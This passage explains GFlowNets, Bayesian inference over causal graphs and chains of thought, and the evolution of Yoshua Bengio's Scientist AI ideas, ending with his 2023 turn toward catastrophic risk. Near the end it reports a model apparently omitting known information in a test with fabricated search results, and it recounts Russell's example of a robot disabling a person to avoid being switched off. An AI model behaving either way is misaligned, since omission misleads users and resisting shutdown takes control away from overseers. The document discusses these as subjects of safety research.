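At each state, the GFlowNet chooses the next step with a probability proportional to the flow through it. Suppose the objects are unordered pairs of letters, with a reward of 1 for AA, 2 for AB and 1 for BB. Then Z is 4, and these flows satisfy the rule:

| Step | Flow | Probability of taking the step |
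|---|---|---|
| Empty → A | 2 | 1/2 |
| Empty → B | 2 | 1/2 |
| A → AA | 1 | 1/2 |
| A → AB | 1 | 1/2 |
| B → AB | 1 | 1/2 |
| B → BB | 1 | 1/2 |

AA and BB each have probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. AB has probability 1/2, because two trajectories lead to it and each carries half of its reward.

Some earlier methods treated the choices as a tree, in which every order of steps ends in a separate object. The tree for this example has four ends, AA, AB, BA and BB, with rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the two orders of AB together have a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. These methods sample each object in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of ways to build it. Ten different pieces that can be added in any order can be put together in 3,628,800 ways, so these methods would sample large objects far more often than small ones, even if the large ones had no higher reward.

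To see why correct flows avoid this error, suppose that the GFlowNet reaches each state s leading to s′ with probability F(s)/Z, where F(s) is the total flow through s. The probability that it reaches s′ is then

Σ (F(s) / Z) × (F(s → s′) / F(s)) = Σ F(s → s′) / Z = F(s′) / Z

The claim holds for the empty object, which has flow Z and probability 1, so it holds for every later state. The flow into a finished object x is R(x), so P(x) = R(x)/Z.

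A neural network estimates the flows. The original training objective, flow matching, penalizes the squared difference between the logarithms of the inflow and the outflow at each state on a trajectory. It uses logarithms because the flow near the start can be exponentially larger than the flow near the end. Emmanuel Bengio and his co-authors took the idea for this objective from temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that corrects each estimate by comparing it with the next. They also proved that the training trajectories can come from a source other than the network, provided they cover everything the correct network could build. Researchers call this off-policy training, and it became one of the method's main attractions.

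### Grids, molecules and the search loop

The first test was a four-dimensional grid with eight positions along each axis, small enough for the researchers to calculate every correct probability. The program started in one corner and could move one position along any axis or stop. Only the regions near the 16 corners gave a substantial reward, and in the hardest version the reward elsewhere was 0.001. As the researchers lowered the reward elsewhere, the MCMC method needed far more samples to find all 16 regions, while the GFlowNet slowed only slightly. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also found them all, but more slowly than the GFlowNet and only with an unusually strong incentive to act at random.

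In the second test, the networks built molecules from a fixed set of chemical blocks, with up to 10^16 possible states and between about 100 and 2,000 choices at each step. The reward came from a neural network that predicted how strongly a molecule binds to the protein soluble epoxide hydrolase, on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 10. That network was trained on 300,000 molecules, of which only 233 scored above 8. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules that scored above 8, and only 39 of them were in the data set.

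Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues measured variety using Tanimoto similarity, which compares the chemical features of two molecules and is 1 when these are identical. Among the 1,000 best molecules from each method, the average similarity was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for MARS, an MCMC method designed for molecules, and 0.62 for PPO. They also counted scaffolds, the core structures of molecules without their side groups. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 scaffolds with a score above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100.

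A user can make a GFlowNet more selective by raising the reward to a power. With an exponent of 4, a molecule that scores 8 turns up 16 times as often as one that scores 4, instead of twice as often. In drug search, the user can choose whatever exponent is convenient, but if the reward is a prior times a likelihood, any exponent other than 1 gives the wrong posterior.

The last experiments imitated the search in batches, which is a form of active learning because the program chooses the data it will learn from:

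1. Train a scoring model on the measurements so far.
2. Train the GFlowNet with the scoring model's output as its reward.
3. Sample a batch of candidates and measure them.
4. Add the results to the data and start again.

For molecules, the measurements came from AutoDock, a program that simulates how a molecule fits into a protein. The search began with 2,000 molecules and added 200 per round. The GFlowNet's candidates were better than those from MARS and less alike, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.64. PPO's training was too unstable to give a result. Because the loop used a simulation instead of laboratory tests, the experiment shows that variety helps when a scoring model learns from a better simulation, but not that the molecules would work as drugs.

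### Detailed balance and trajectory balance

Flow matching has two practical drawbacks. At every state, it has to list all the earlier states that could have led there. It also passes corrections back slowly, because each update compares a state only with its neighbors. When the network finds a high reward at the end of a long trajectory, it may take many more visits to change the first steps.

Yoshua Bengio and others removed the need for the lists with detailed balance, an objective they introduced in *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021). It uses two sets of probabilities:

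P_F(s′|s) = F(s → s′) / F(s) and P_B(s|s′) = F(s → s′) / F(s′)

P_F is the forward policy, which chooses the next step. P_B is the backward policy, which gives the probability that the GFlowNet came to s′ from s. Multiplying each by its denominator gives the same flow, so

F(s) P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) P_B(s|s′)

The backward probabilities for a given s′ add up to 1, so summing the equation over all the states s that lead to s′ shows that the inflow to s′ is F(s′). The forward probabilities out of s′ also add up to 1, so the outflow is F(s′) too. Detailed balance therefore implies that flow is conserved. But the equation still covers only one step, and *GFlowNet Foundations* acknowledges that corrections spread slowly.

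Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, solved this by multiplying the equations for all the steps of a trajectory. The flow of each intermediate state then appears on both sides and cancels out:

Z × P_F(s₁|s₀) × … × P_F(x|sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀|s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁|x)

If this holds for every trajectory, summing both sides over all the trajectories that end in x gives Z × P(x) on the left and R(x) on the right, because the backward probabilities of those trajectories add up to 1. So P(x) = R(x)/Z, as required. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side, and the network learns Z as a single extra number.

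The pairs example shows how the loss corrects a mistake. Suppose the network's Z is already 4, P_B splits evenly between the two routes to AB, and the forward policy makes the tree method's error, choosing B with probability 2/3 after choosing A first. On the trajectory to AB, the left side is 4 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and the right side is 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the loss is (log 4/3)², or about 0.08. On the trajectory to AA, the left side is 2/3 and the right side is 1, so the loss is about 0.16. Training therefore makes AB less likely and AA more likely until A and B are equally likely as the second choice.

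Many sets of flows give the correct probabilities. For example, all of AB's reward could flow through A, with the network choosing A first three quarters of the time. Fixing the backward policy picks out one solution, while learning it lets the network find an easier one. On a 64 × 64 grid, learning the backward policy made training much faster.

Trajectory balance ran up to five times as fast as flow matching on the molecule task, mostly because it doesn't have to list earlier states, and it produced more varied molecules. Whitammer and colleagues also trained networks to write peptides, which are short proteins, and rewarded each one according to a classifier's estimate of the probability that it would kill microbes. The 100 best peptides from trajectory balance had an average reward of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the older GFlowNet objectives and 0.80 for the better of two reinforcement-learning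 methods. They differed from one another by 18 edits on average, compared with about 8 for both reinforcement-learning methods. Because the new loss relies on whole random trajectories, its updates can be noisier.

### Biological sequences and an imperfect score

*Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Moksh Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) added an uncertainty estimate and off-policy training to the search loop. Disagreement within an ensemble of networks measured the scoring model's uncertainty. The reward combined this uncertainty with the predicted score, so that the GFlowNet would also propose sequences whose predicted scores were uncertain. The off-policy training used sequences with known scores. On the peptide task, the GFlowNet learned best when half of its training trajectories came from these sequences.

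They compared the method with several others on three tasks. The peptide search ran for ten rounds of 1,000 candidates each. The other two tasks allowed a single batch of 128 candidates. One was to design eight-letter DNA sequences that bind to human proteins, and the other was to design variants of GFP, a protein that glows. They measured diversity as the average distance between the best candidates.

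| Method | Peptides: score | Diversity | DNA: score | Diversity | GFP: score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet with both additions | 0.93 | 22.3 | 0.84 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 21.6 |
| GFlowNet without them | 0.87 | 11.3 | 0.72 | 4.7 | not listed | not listed |
| DynaPPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.94 | 12.1 | 0.58 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| COMs (improves known sequences) | 0.76 | 19.4 | 0.74 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 8.6 |

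On peptides, the full method matched DynaPPO's score with almost twice the diversity. The plain GFlowNet's peptides were no more diverse than DynaPPO's, so sampling in proportion to reward did not produce the extra diversity by itself. When Jain and colleagues kept the known sequences but replaced the ensemble with a single scoring model, diversity fell from 22.3 to 16.4. On the DNA task, the full method had the best score but less diversity than most competitors.

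The GFlowNet failed on the GFP task. The data consisted of mutated versions of one protein, and a scoring model trained on a biased part of such data can give high scores to sequences that don't glow. COMs stayed close to known proteins, but the GFlowNet built new ones from scratch and sampled wrongly high-scoring sequences as readily as correctly scored ones. The published paper originally reported different results for this task, which the researchers later corrected. A GFlowNet that samples theories would have the same weakness, because even perfect sampling cannot correct a bad prior or likelihood.

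Because it seeks variety, a GFlowNet does not always find the highest-scoring candidates, as *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) notes. This matters much more when someone needs one excellent molecule than when they want an average over many theories. By then the method had spread well beyond drug search. *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) lists uses in causal discovery, latent-variable models and the scheduling of computations.

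### The connection to variational inference

The intermediate states of a GFlowNet can be seen as latent variables. A finished pair AB does not reveal whether A or B came first, just as a picture does not reveal the hidden states behind it. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, used this parallel to connect GFlowNets with the methods behind the variational autoencoder. The forward policy gives every trajectory τ a probability P_F(τ). The rewards and the backward policy together define the target, P_B(τ), which is R(x) times the backward probabilities along τ, divided by the true Z. They prove that when the training trajectories come from the forward policy itself,

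average gradient of the trajectory balance loss = 2 × gradient of KL(P_F‖P_B)

Both gradients are with respect to the forward policy. This is the same direction of KL divergence that the variational autoencoder minimizes, so a GFlowNet that trains only on its own samples also tends to drop modes. But its estimate of Z acts as a baseline that makes the updates less noisy. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) has since extended trajectory balance to a family of losses that can also tune language models.

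Variational methods and trajectory balance differ when the training trajectories don't come from the forward policy. KL(P_F‖P_B) is an average over the forward policy's samples, so a variational method has to reweight any others, much as reweighted wake-sleep does, and a few very large weights can dominate an update. Trajectory balance needs no weights because its equation has to hold on every trajectory. If the network is flexible enough to satisfy the equation on all of them, the choice of samples only determines which violations training corrects first.

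Whitammer and colleagues compared the methods on a 128 × 128 grid with four separate high-reward regions. Methods that minimize KL(P_B‖P_F) found all four regions fastest but modeled them imprecisely. Methods that minimize KL(P_F‖P_B) could reach a low loss without finding every region. Trajectory balance found all four and fitted them well, and it gained the most from off-policy samples. On the molecule task, off-policy trajectory balance also gave the best fit, while off-policy samples made the variational method worse.

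The difference was largest in a small test on causal graphs with five variables, where the exact posterior is known. The mismatch with that posterior, which is 0 for a perfect fit, was about 0.0005 for off-policy trajectory balance, 0.28 when the network trained only on its own samples, and 0.66 for the off-policy variational method.

### The connection to reinforcement learning

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable choices to the usual reward. Its ideal policy follows each trajectory with a probability proportional to e raised to the total reward. If the total reward is log R(x), each trajectory to x gets a weight of R(x), so an object with n(x) trajectories gets a weight of n(x)R(x). The same overcounting gave AB a probability of 2/3. *GFlowNet Foundations* concluded that this method and GFlowNets agree only when the choices form a tree.

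*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) showed that this conclusion was wrong. Adding log P_B(s|s′) to the reward at every step corrects it. In the pairs example with an even backward policy, each route to AB then has weight 2 × 1/2 = 1, so AB has a total weight of 2, while AA and BB keep their weights of 1. With this correction, standard reinforcement-learning algorithms matched or outperformed established GFlowNet methods, contrary to some of the earlier results.

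Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, extended the correction to rewards that arrive during construction. They also proved that trajectory balance is equivalent to Path Consistency Learning, a 2017 reinforcement-learning algorithm, when the latter uses the corrected reward. The training algorithms are therefore less original than they first seemed. Their target is still distinctive because it is a distribution over finished objects that does not depend on how many ways there are to build them. The backward policy makes this independence possible in all of these versions.

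GFlowNets borrow the terms "action", "policy" and "reward" from reinforcement learning, but with different meanings. A robot's actions change its surroundings and its reward depends on what happens there, whereas a GFlowNet's actions only add pieces to a description in a computer's memory, and its reward determines how often each finished description should appear. This is why a method so close to reinforcement learning could appeal to someone designing a system without goals. The drug-search loop around the GFlowNet is closer to an agent, since it chooses experiments to find strong binders and learns from the results.

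### Modes that training does not reach

The guarantee that P(x) = R(x)/Z requires the equations to hold on every trajectory, but training checks only the trajectories it samples. Suppose the network in the pairs example always starts with A, estimates Z as 2, and chooses AA or AB with equal probability. On the trajectory to AA, the left side of the trajectory balance equation is 2 × 1/2 = 1, and the right side is also 1. On the trajectory through A to AB, the left side is again 1, and the right side is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The loss is therefore zero on every trajectory the network follows, even though it never produces BB, which should appear a quarter of the time.

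Off-policy exploration is supposed to keep a GFlowNet from getting stuck in one mode, and the first molecule experiments took a random step 5 percent of the time for this purpose. Recent work suggests that such exploration is often too weak. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) describes getting stuck in this way as a main reason why GFlowNets fail to explore. According to *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025), the problem reinforces itself. The network rarely visits modes that are hard to reach, so they contribute little to its updates, and it keeps visiting the easy ones. The paper proposes training further networks in sequence, each concentrating on what the earlier ones covered poorly. This improved coverage on artificial problems and on peptides.

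Ordinary training can miss many modes. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) changes the balance between exploring and returning to known rewards. On a task of building small sets of items, this increased the number of modes found by only 6.8 percent for trajectory balance. But on medium-sized sets it found 735 percent more modes than an improved version of detailed balance, which therefore found at most about 12 percent of all the modes.

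In principle, more training would reach every mode, but as with reweighted wake-sleep, it can take far too long. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) points out that the training time needed grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the path to a mode. A path with five steps that each have a probability of 1 percent takes about ten billion trajectories to find. The paper proposes training a population of networks that miss different modes, so that a mode is lost only if all of them miss it.

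Simply training several networks does not have this effect. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) trained three independent networks with trajectory balance on a 31 × 31 grid that has one ring of high reward near the start and another far away. The region around the distant ring should receive 80 percent of the probability. In each of three repetitions, all three networks concentrated on the near ring and gave the distant one almost no probability. A version that divides the space among the networks reduced the error from 0.80 to 0.08, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The grid has only 961 cells, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen in larger problems, but it does show that agreement between separately trained networks is poor evidence that they have found every region of high reward.

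On large problems, such a failure is also hard to detect. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) proves bounds on how far a trained GFlowNet can be from its target, but these bounds depend on the worst error on any complete trajectory, which makes them impractical in many cases. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the mismatch to the expected loss instead, but an estimate of that loss still depends on which trajectories one samples. Researchers therefore often count the modes that different methods find. This can show that one method found more than another, but not how many both missed.

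## Distributions over theories and the split between model and inference, 2022 to early 2023

In 2022, Deleu and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to sample theories, in the form of causal graphs, instead of molecules. When Bengio outlined Scientist AI in May 2023, he cited their paper and three others as recent examples of neural networks that approximate Bayesian calculations. All four were small experiments compared with the system he had in mind, and each lacked something that system would need.

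### Causal graphs built one arrow at a time

The method of Deleu and colleagues, DAG-GFlowNet, starts from a graph with no arrows and at each step either adds one arrow or stops. Arrows that would close a loop get probability zero, so every sample is a valid causal graph. The reward is the numerator of Bayes' rule:

R(G) = P(G) × P(data | G)

Suppose there are two variables, A and B. The graph with no arrow has a reward of 1, and the graphs A → B and B → A each have a reward of 3. A correctly trained GFlowNet then stops without adding an arrow with probability 1/7, and adds A → B or B → A with probability 3/7 each. After adding one arrow, it has to stop because no legal arrow is left. It therefore produces the two directions equally often and never together, which was impossible with the independent arrow probabilities of 2019.

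The likelihood of a graph averages over all possible strengths of its arrows. Deleu and colleagues used standard formulas for this, which cover linear relations with Gaussian noise and variables with a few discrete values. With these formulas, the log reward is a sum of one score per variable:

log R(G) = Σⱼ score(Xⱼ, direct causes of Xⱼ)

Adding an arrow into Xⱼ changes only one term, so training can compute the change in reward without rescoring the whole graph. This works only if the mechanisms are simple and the data include every variable, whereas Scientist AI would need theories with latent variables.

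To compare the GFlowNet's estimates with exact posteriors on five variables, the researchers generated 100 data points from each of 20 random graphs. They checked the probability of each arrow, of a directed path between each pair of variables, and of one variable belonging to another's Markov blanket (its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects). The estimates correlated strongly with the exact values. These probabilities could be right even if the distribution over whole graphs were wrong, but Whitammer and colleagues later compared whole distributions and also found a close match.

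On larger graphs, Deleu and colleagues compared DAG-GFlowNet with six other methods: two based on MCMC, two that rerun an ordinary graph search on resampled data (bootstrapping), and two variational methods. It was competitive with all of them on graphs with 20 variables and about 40 arrows. With 50 variables it was still competitive, but its results varied more, partly because the network did not fit the training equations well.

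They also used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, for which biologists have a reference graph with 17 arrows. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a true arrow above a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Arrows per graph | Differences from the reference graph | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC³ (MCMC) | 11.0 | 22.7 | 0.508 |
| Gadget (MCMC) | 10.6 | 21.8 | 0.479 |
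| Bootstrap GES | 11.1 | 23.1 | 0.548 |
| Bootstrap PC | 7.8 | 20.7 | 0.520 |
| DiBS (variational) | 12.6 | 23.3 | 0.518 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 4.1 | 18.1 | 0.510 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.3 | 22.9 | 0.541 |

Every method did worse on that measure than a graph with no arrows, which would differ from the reference graph by only 17. The reference graph may be incomplete, but even a perfect sampler would have had trouble, because observational data alone provide little information about the direction of the arrows. The methods did differ in how varied their samples were. BCD Nets produced only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples, while DAG-GFlowNet covered many Markov equivalence classes and often several graphs within a class.

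On a larger data set of 5,400 measurements, which included six kinds of intervention, DAG-GFlowNet reached an AUROC of 0.700. MC³ reached 0.665, and the exact arrow probabilities that earlier researchers had computed reached 0.816. DAG-GFlowNet's margin over random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, was therefore less than two-thirds of the exact posterior's.

More data also makes the training harder. If each observation favors an arrow by 1 percent, adding that arrow multiplies the graph's reward by 2.7 after 100 observations and by about 4 × 10^21 after 5,000. The network has to match these differences in reward. Scaling down the log rewards would make that easier, but it would change the posterior, as an exponent on the reward does. Deleu and colleagues left the problem open, and it matters for a system meant to learn from most of what people have written.

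### Training on invented data sets

DAG-GFlowNet has to train from scratch for every data set. Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, trained one network to handle many. They repeatedly drew a random graph, gave it random mechanisms, and generated data from it, including data from interventions. They trained a transformer to reproduce each graph from its data, one possible arrow at a time. This is the sleep phase of the Helmholtz machine, with a generative model that people fix in advance. It minimizes KL(p‖q), and a sufficiently large network would learn the exact posterior for graphs and data of the kind it trained on.

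The method beat its competitors on invented graphs with up to 80 variables. The researchers then tested it on three published networks, again with simulated data and interventions, and counted wrong arrows:

| Network | Variables | Empty graph | Best of nine earlier methods | Ke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Sachs | 11 | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| Child | 20 | 25 | 14 | 10 |

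The comparison does not include the 2019 method for unknown interventions, which had recovered the Asia network without a mistake. The neural network chose the more probable option for each arrow in turn, so these scores measure the accuracy of its best guess, not of its probabilities.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, skipped the graph altogether. Their network receives a table of labeled rows and an unlabeled row, and gives probabilities for the missing label. Half of the tables it trained on came from random causal graphs, with a preference for small ones, and half from random neural networks. The training loss is the average of

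−log q(missing label | its row, the labeled rows)

To see why this leads to the posterior predictive, suppose half of all invented data sets come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. The network sees one head and has to predict the next toss. The first toss is heads in 70 percent of the data sets (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), and the first two are both heads in 53 percent (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.81). The best estimate of the probability of another head is therefore 0.53 / 0.70, or about 76 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because after one head the biased coin has a posterior probability of about 0.64, and 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 is 0.76. The network only has to learn how often heads follows heads in its training data, without being told which coin produced each data set.

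TabPFN was trained on about 9.2 million synthetic tables for 20 hours on eight graphics cards. On 18 real tables, its average rank among eight entries was 2.9, compared with 4.0 for AutoGluon, a program that searches for a good combination of standard models. TabPFN took 0.6 seconds per table, while AutoGluon took most of an hour. The 18 tables suited TabPFN because they had at most 1,000 training rows, 100 columns and 10 classes, and contained only numbers, with no missing values. It did less well on tables with categorical columns or missing values.

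TabPFN is probably the clearest success of the four, since it did approximate Bayesian averaging on real data with very little computation per question. But it contains no theory that a person could inspect, and it predicts labels from observations without predicting the effects of interventions. It also depends on a handwritten program that generates synthetic tables. Nobody has a comparable generator for everything Scientist AI is supposed to understand, so the system would have to learn one.

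### Learning the generative model too

Hu, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNet-EM for learning compositional latent variable models*, trained the generative model and the network that does the inference together. EM stands for expectation-maximization, an older algorithm that alternates between two steps:

- **E-step.** A GFlowNet learns to build a hidden explanation z for each data point x. Its reward is again prior times likelihood, p(z) × p(x | z).
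- **M-step.** The GFlowNet proposes explanations for real data, and training adjusts the generative model to fit them, as in the wake phase of the Helmholtz machine.

Every M-step changes the rewards the GFlowNet learned from, so the basic method updates the generative model only while the GFlowNet's average loss is below a threshold. Hu and colleagues also added a sleep phase to guard against missing modes.

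A small test used data from 16 clusters of points arranged in four groups of four. A point might belong to the left cluster of one group or the right cluster of the next, which separate guesses about the group and the position cannot express. A method that made such guesses reached an average log-likelihood of −7.26 per point. GFlowNet-EM reached −5.77, about the same as exact EM at −5.79.

A harder test was to learn a grammar from English sentences of up to 20 words. The hidden explanation of a sentence is its parse tree, and the researchers scored how much the inferred trees overlapped with trees drawn by people, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a simple grammar, GFlowNet-EM scored 34.9, compared with 31.2 for exact samples from the posterior and 39.5 for a calculation that sums over every tree. With a richer grammar, for which those exact methods are impractical, it scored 38.7 and MCMC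 scored 19.0. The richer grammar also predicted the words better than the simple one. The highest score, 48.4, came from adding a preference for certain tree shapes, but the program had learned these shapes from trees drawn by people, so this score relied on some information about what the test measured.

GFlowNet-EM learns a distribution over the explanations of each sentence but a single grammar. If two grammars fit equally well, it keeps only one. DAG-GFlowNet keeps many theories but cannot handle latent variables. Scientist AI requires many theories that each contain latent variables, which neither method provides.

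### Chains of thought as hidden explanations

Later in 2023, Bengio's group applied the same idea to language models. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes between a question and its answer. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treated it as a latent variable. For a question X, a chain Z and an answer Y, the posterior is

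p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

where the sum runs over all possible chains Z′. A language model can easily compute p(XZY) for a given chain, but it writes from left to right and cannot directly sample a chain that fits an answer further on.

One of their examples begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." Suppose the model gives "She meowed" a probability of 0.03 as the next sentence and "She ate a mouse" 0.01, but the ending has a probability of 0.01 after the meow and 0.12 after the mouse. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0003 for the meow and 0.0012 for the mouse, so the mouse is four times as likely under the posterior, even though a model writing from left to right would produce the meow three times as often. Hu and colleagues started from a copy of the language model and tuned it as a GFlowNet, with p(XZY) as the reward.

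A toy test shows how GFlowNet training differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. A model asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100 strongly favored some numbers. PPO training, which rewarded every valid number equally, taught it to give valid numbers but gave it no incentive to choose them evenly. With GFlowNet training, the divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

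In the main reasoning test, a six-billion-parameter model had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that accepts only two at a time. It trained on 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers, none with more than four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
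| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO found chains that the base model scored highly but that were not valid calls to the calculator. The GFlowNet used the same kind of reward, and Hu and colleagues think it did better because it did not converge on one type of high-scoring chain. On another task, classifying sentences about films as fact or opinion, GFlowNet tuning beat supervised fine-tuning by 71 percent to 64 with 10 labeled examples and by 81 percent to 69 with 20. It was slightly behind with 50.

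In his May 2023 essay, Bengio had written that the Bayesian approach might remove both hallucination and the difficulty with multi-step reasoning. These results support the claim about reasoning, at least for short sums and small models, but not the claim about hallucination. Hu and colleagues say their method improves inference and not the model's knowledge, so it leaves hallucination and miscalibration unchanged. If the language model has learned something false, even a perfect sample from its posterior will reflect the error.

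### A compact model and a large inference machine

Bengio and Hu discuss this distinction between knowledge and inference in their early 2023 essay, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They define reasoning as answering questions from a source of knowledge, and argue that knowledge and inference call for networks of very different sizes.

Their example is the game of Go. The rules are few, and a world model that had learned them from recorded games could explain games it had never seen. Playing well takes a very large network, because good moves are rare among an enormous number of possible continuations. The world model should therefore be compact. It has to learn from limited data, and with too much freedom it would fit chance patterns in that data. The inference machine should be as large as possible, since a larger network can approximate the answers better.

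A large network normally needs a lot of data, but here the world model can supply it. Someone, or some program, makes up a question, and training measures how well the inference machine's answer agrees with the world model. The number of questions is limited only by computing power. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* describes a simple version, in which a network Ŝ learns a sum that is too long to compute. For a question x, one draws a theory y at random according to its probability, looks up its answer R(x, y) and reduces the loss

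(Ŝ(x) − R(x, y))²

The number that minimizes the average squared error is the mean of the drawn answers, which is the posterior predictive (0.093 in the pump example). The network learns it without summing over all the theories.

Bengio and Hu argue that current language models suffer from using one network both to model the world and to do inference. The network has to be large to do inference, and that size lets it learn an overcomplicated model of the world. The argument is plausible, but the example of Go makes separating the two look easier than it is. The rules of Go are short, complete and certain, so the games a program invents for training follow the same rules as real ones. In other domains, the world model is learned from finite data and may be wrong, and an inference machine trained on unlimited questions would then learn to reproduce its errors very precisely. This is why Bengio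 and Hu also want the world model to represent its own uncertainty.

The essay argues for the split only on grounds of reliability and reasoning. It mentions factual errors, unpredictable behavior and overconfident, unsafe decisions, but not loss of control or AI systems with goals of their own. Scientist AI is now known as a way to prevent those last two risks, but Bengio arrived at most of its architecture before he had that motive.

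### How the forecast about scaling fared

Bengio and Hu wrote that "further scaling is unlikely to resolve these reliability issues." Their main evidence was the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already weakened that evidence by reporting that, with still larger models, performance kept getting worse on only four of eleven such tasks.

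Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering, are a tougher test of the forecast. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its first such model, o1, solved 74 percent of the problems in a difficult school mathematics contest, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Later models improved much further in mathematics and programming. The essay was wrong if it meant that models of this general kind would stay poor at multi-step reasoning.

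It is less clear that scaling alone explains the gains, because reasoning models were also trained differently and used more computation on each question. Bengio and Hu had suggested, as a short-term step, giving language models an "inner voice" that works as a latent variable, and a chain of thought is close to that. Training on problems with checkable answers also resembles their idea of training on unlimited questions, with an automatic grader in place of the world model. *Proof Flow* (2024), which tunes a language model with GFlowNets to write formal proofs, presents the two approaches as compatible, since a network that has learned to sample good proofs makes each extra attempt at run time more useful. But reasoning models still keep knowledge and inference in one network, so these gains did not require splitting them.

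Calibration did not improve in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after it was trained to predict text, but matched less closely after further training as an assistant. So a single large network can be well calibrated on some questions, contrary to what the essay would suggest, and later training can make it less so. In a 2025 test with questions about people, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave more correct answers than o1 (59 percent to 47) but also more false ones (33 percent to 16). It attempted more questions, including many it should have declined.

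Honesty is a separate problem, because a model can have the correct information and leave it out of its answer, as Claude Opus 4.5 apparently did in Anthropic's test with fabricated search results. Better knowledge or inference would not have fixed its answer. It is unknown whether separating the world model from inference would have helped, because nobody has built such a system at a comparable scale.

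Bengio's explanation has since moved away from size. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he said that making an AI honest requires a different training objective and different data processing, starting from a predictor that has not gone through reinforcement learning.

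## Bengio's change of mind about catastrophic risk, 2023

In early 2023, Bengio was still writing about how to make AI more reliable and better at reasoning. By July, he had told the US Senate that people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, perhaps within a few years. He had known the main arguments for this risk since at least 2019. He first revised his forecast of when such systems would exist, and then his view of his own research.

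### Before ChatGPT

In January 2016, Will Knight of *MIT Technology Review* asked Bengio whether people should worry about how quickly AI was advancing. Bengio replied that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress" that researchers had made.

He nevertheless took an interest in safety research. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2.4 million over four years to Mila for technical research on potential risks from advanced AI (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017). Bengio and his co-investigators were to receive $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University $800,000. Bengio had told the funder that he could use $400,000 a year productively for this work, and it gave his group the full amount. Open Philanthropy thought his views on AI safety overlapped significantly with its own and let him choose the safety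 projects, although some of its advisers had reservations about his plan. The grant announcement describes intentions and doesn't show how much safety research followed.

Bengio had also supervised the master's work of David Krueger, who was very concerned about the risk. Bengio did not pay much attention to it then, as he told Garrison Lovely in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an autumn 2023 interview.

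In 2019, Bengio read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that AI systems may pursue goals that differ from what people intended. That autumn, Bengio joined a Facebook debate with Russell, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

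Russell gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If the reward is 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that a person switches the robot off on the way, the robot's expected reward is 0.99. If it can press a button that disables the person, its expected reward rises to 1, so the best policy is to press the button, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal.

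LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.01 for disabling the person would be enough. But the penalty covers only that harm, and Russell doubted that designers could write down everything people care about in advance.

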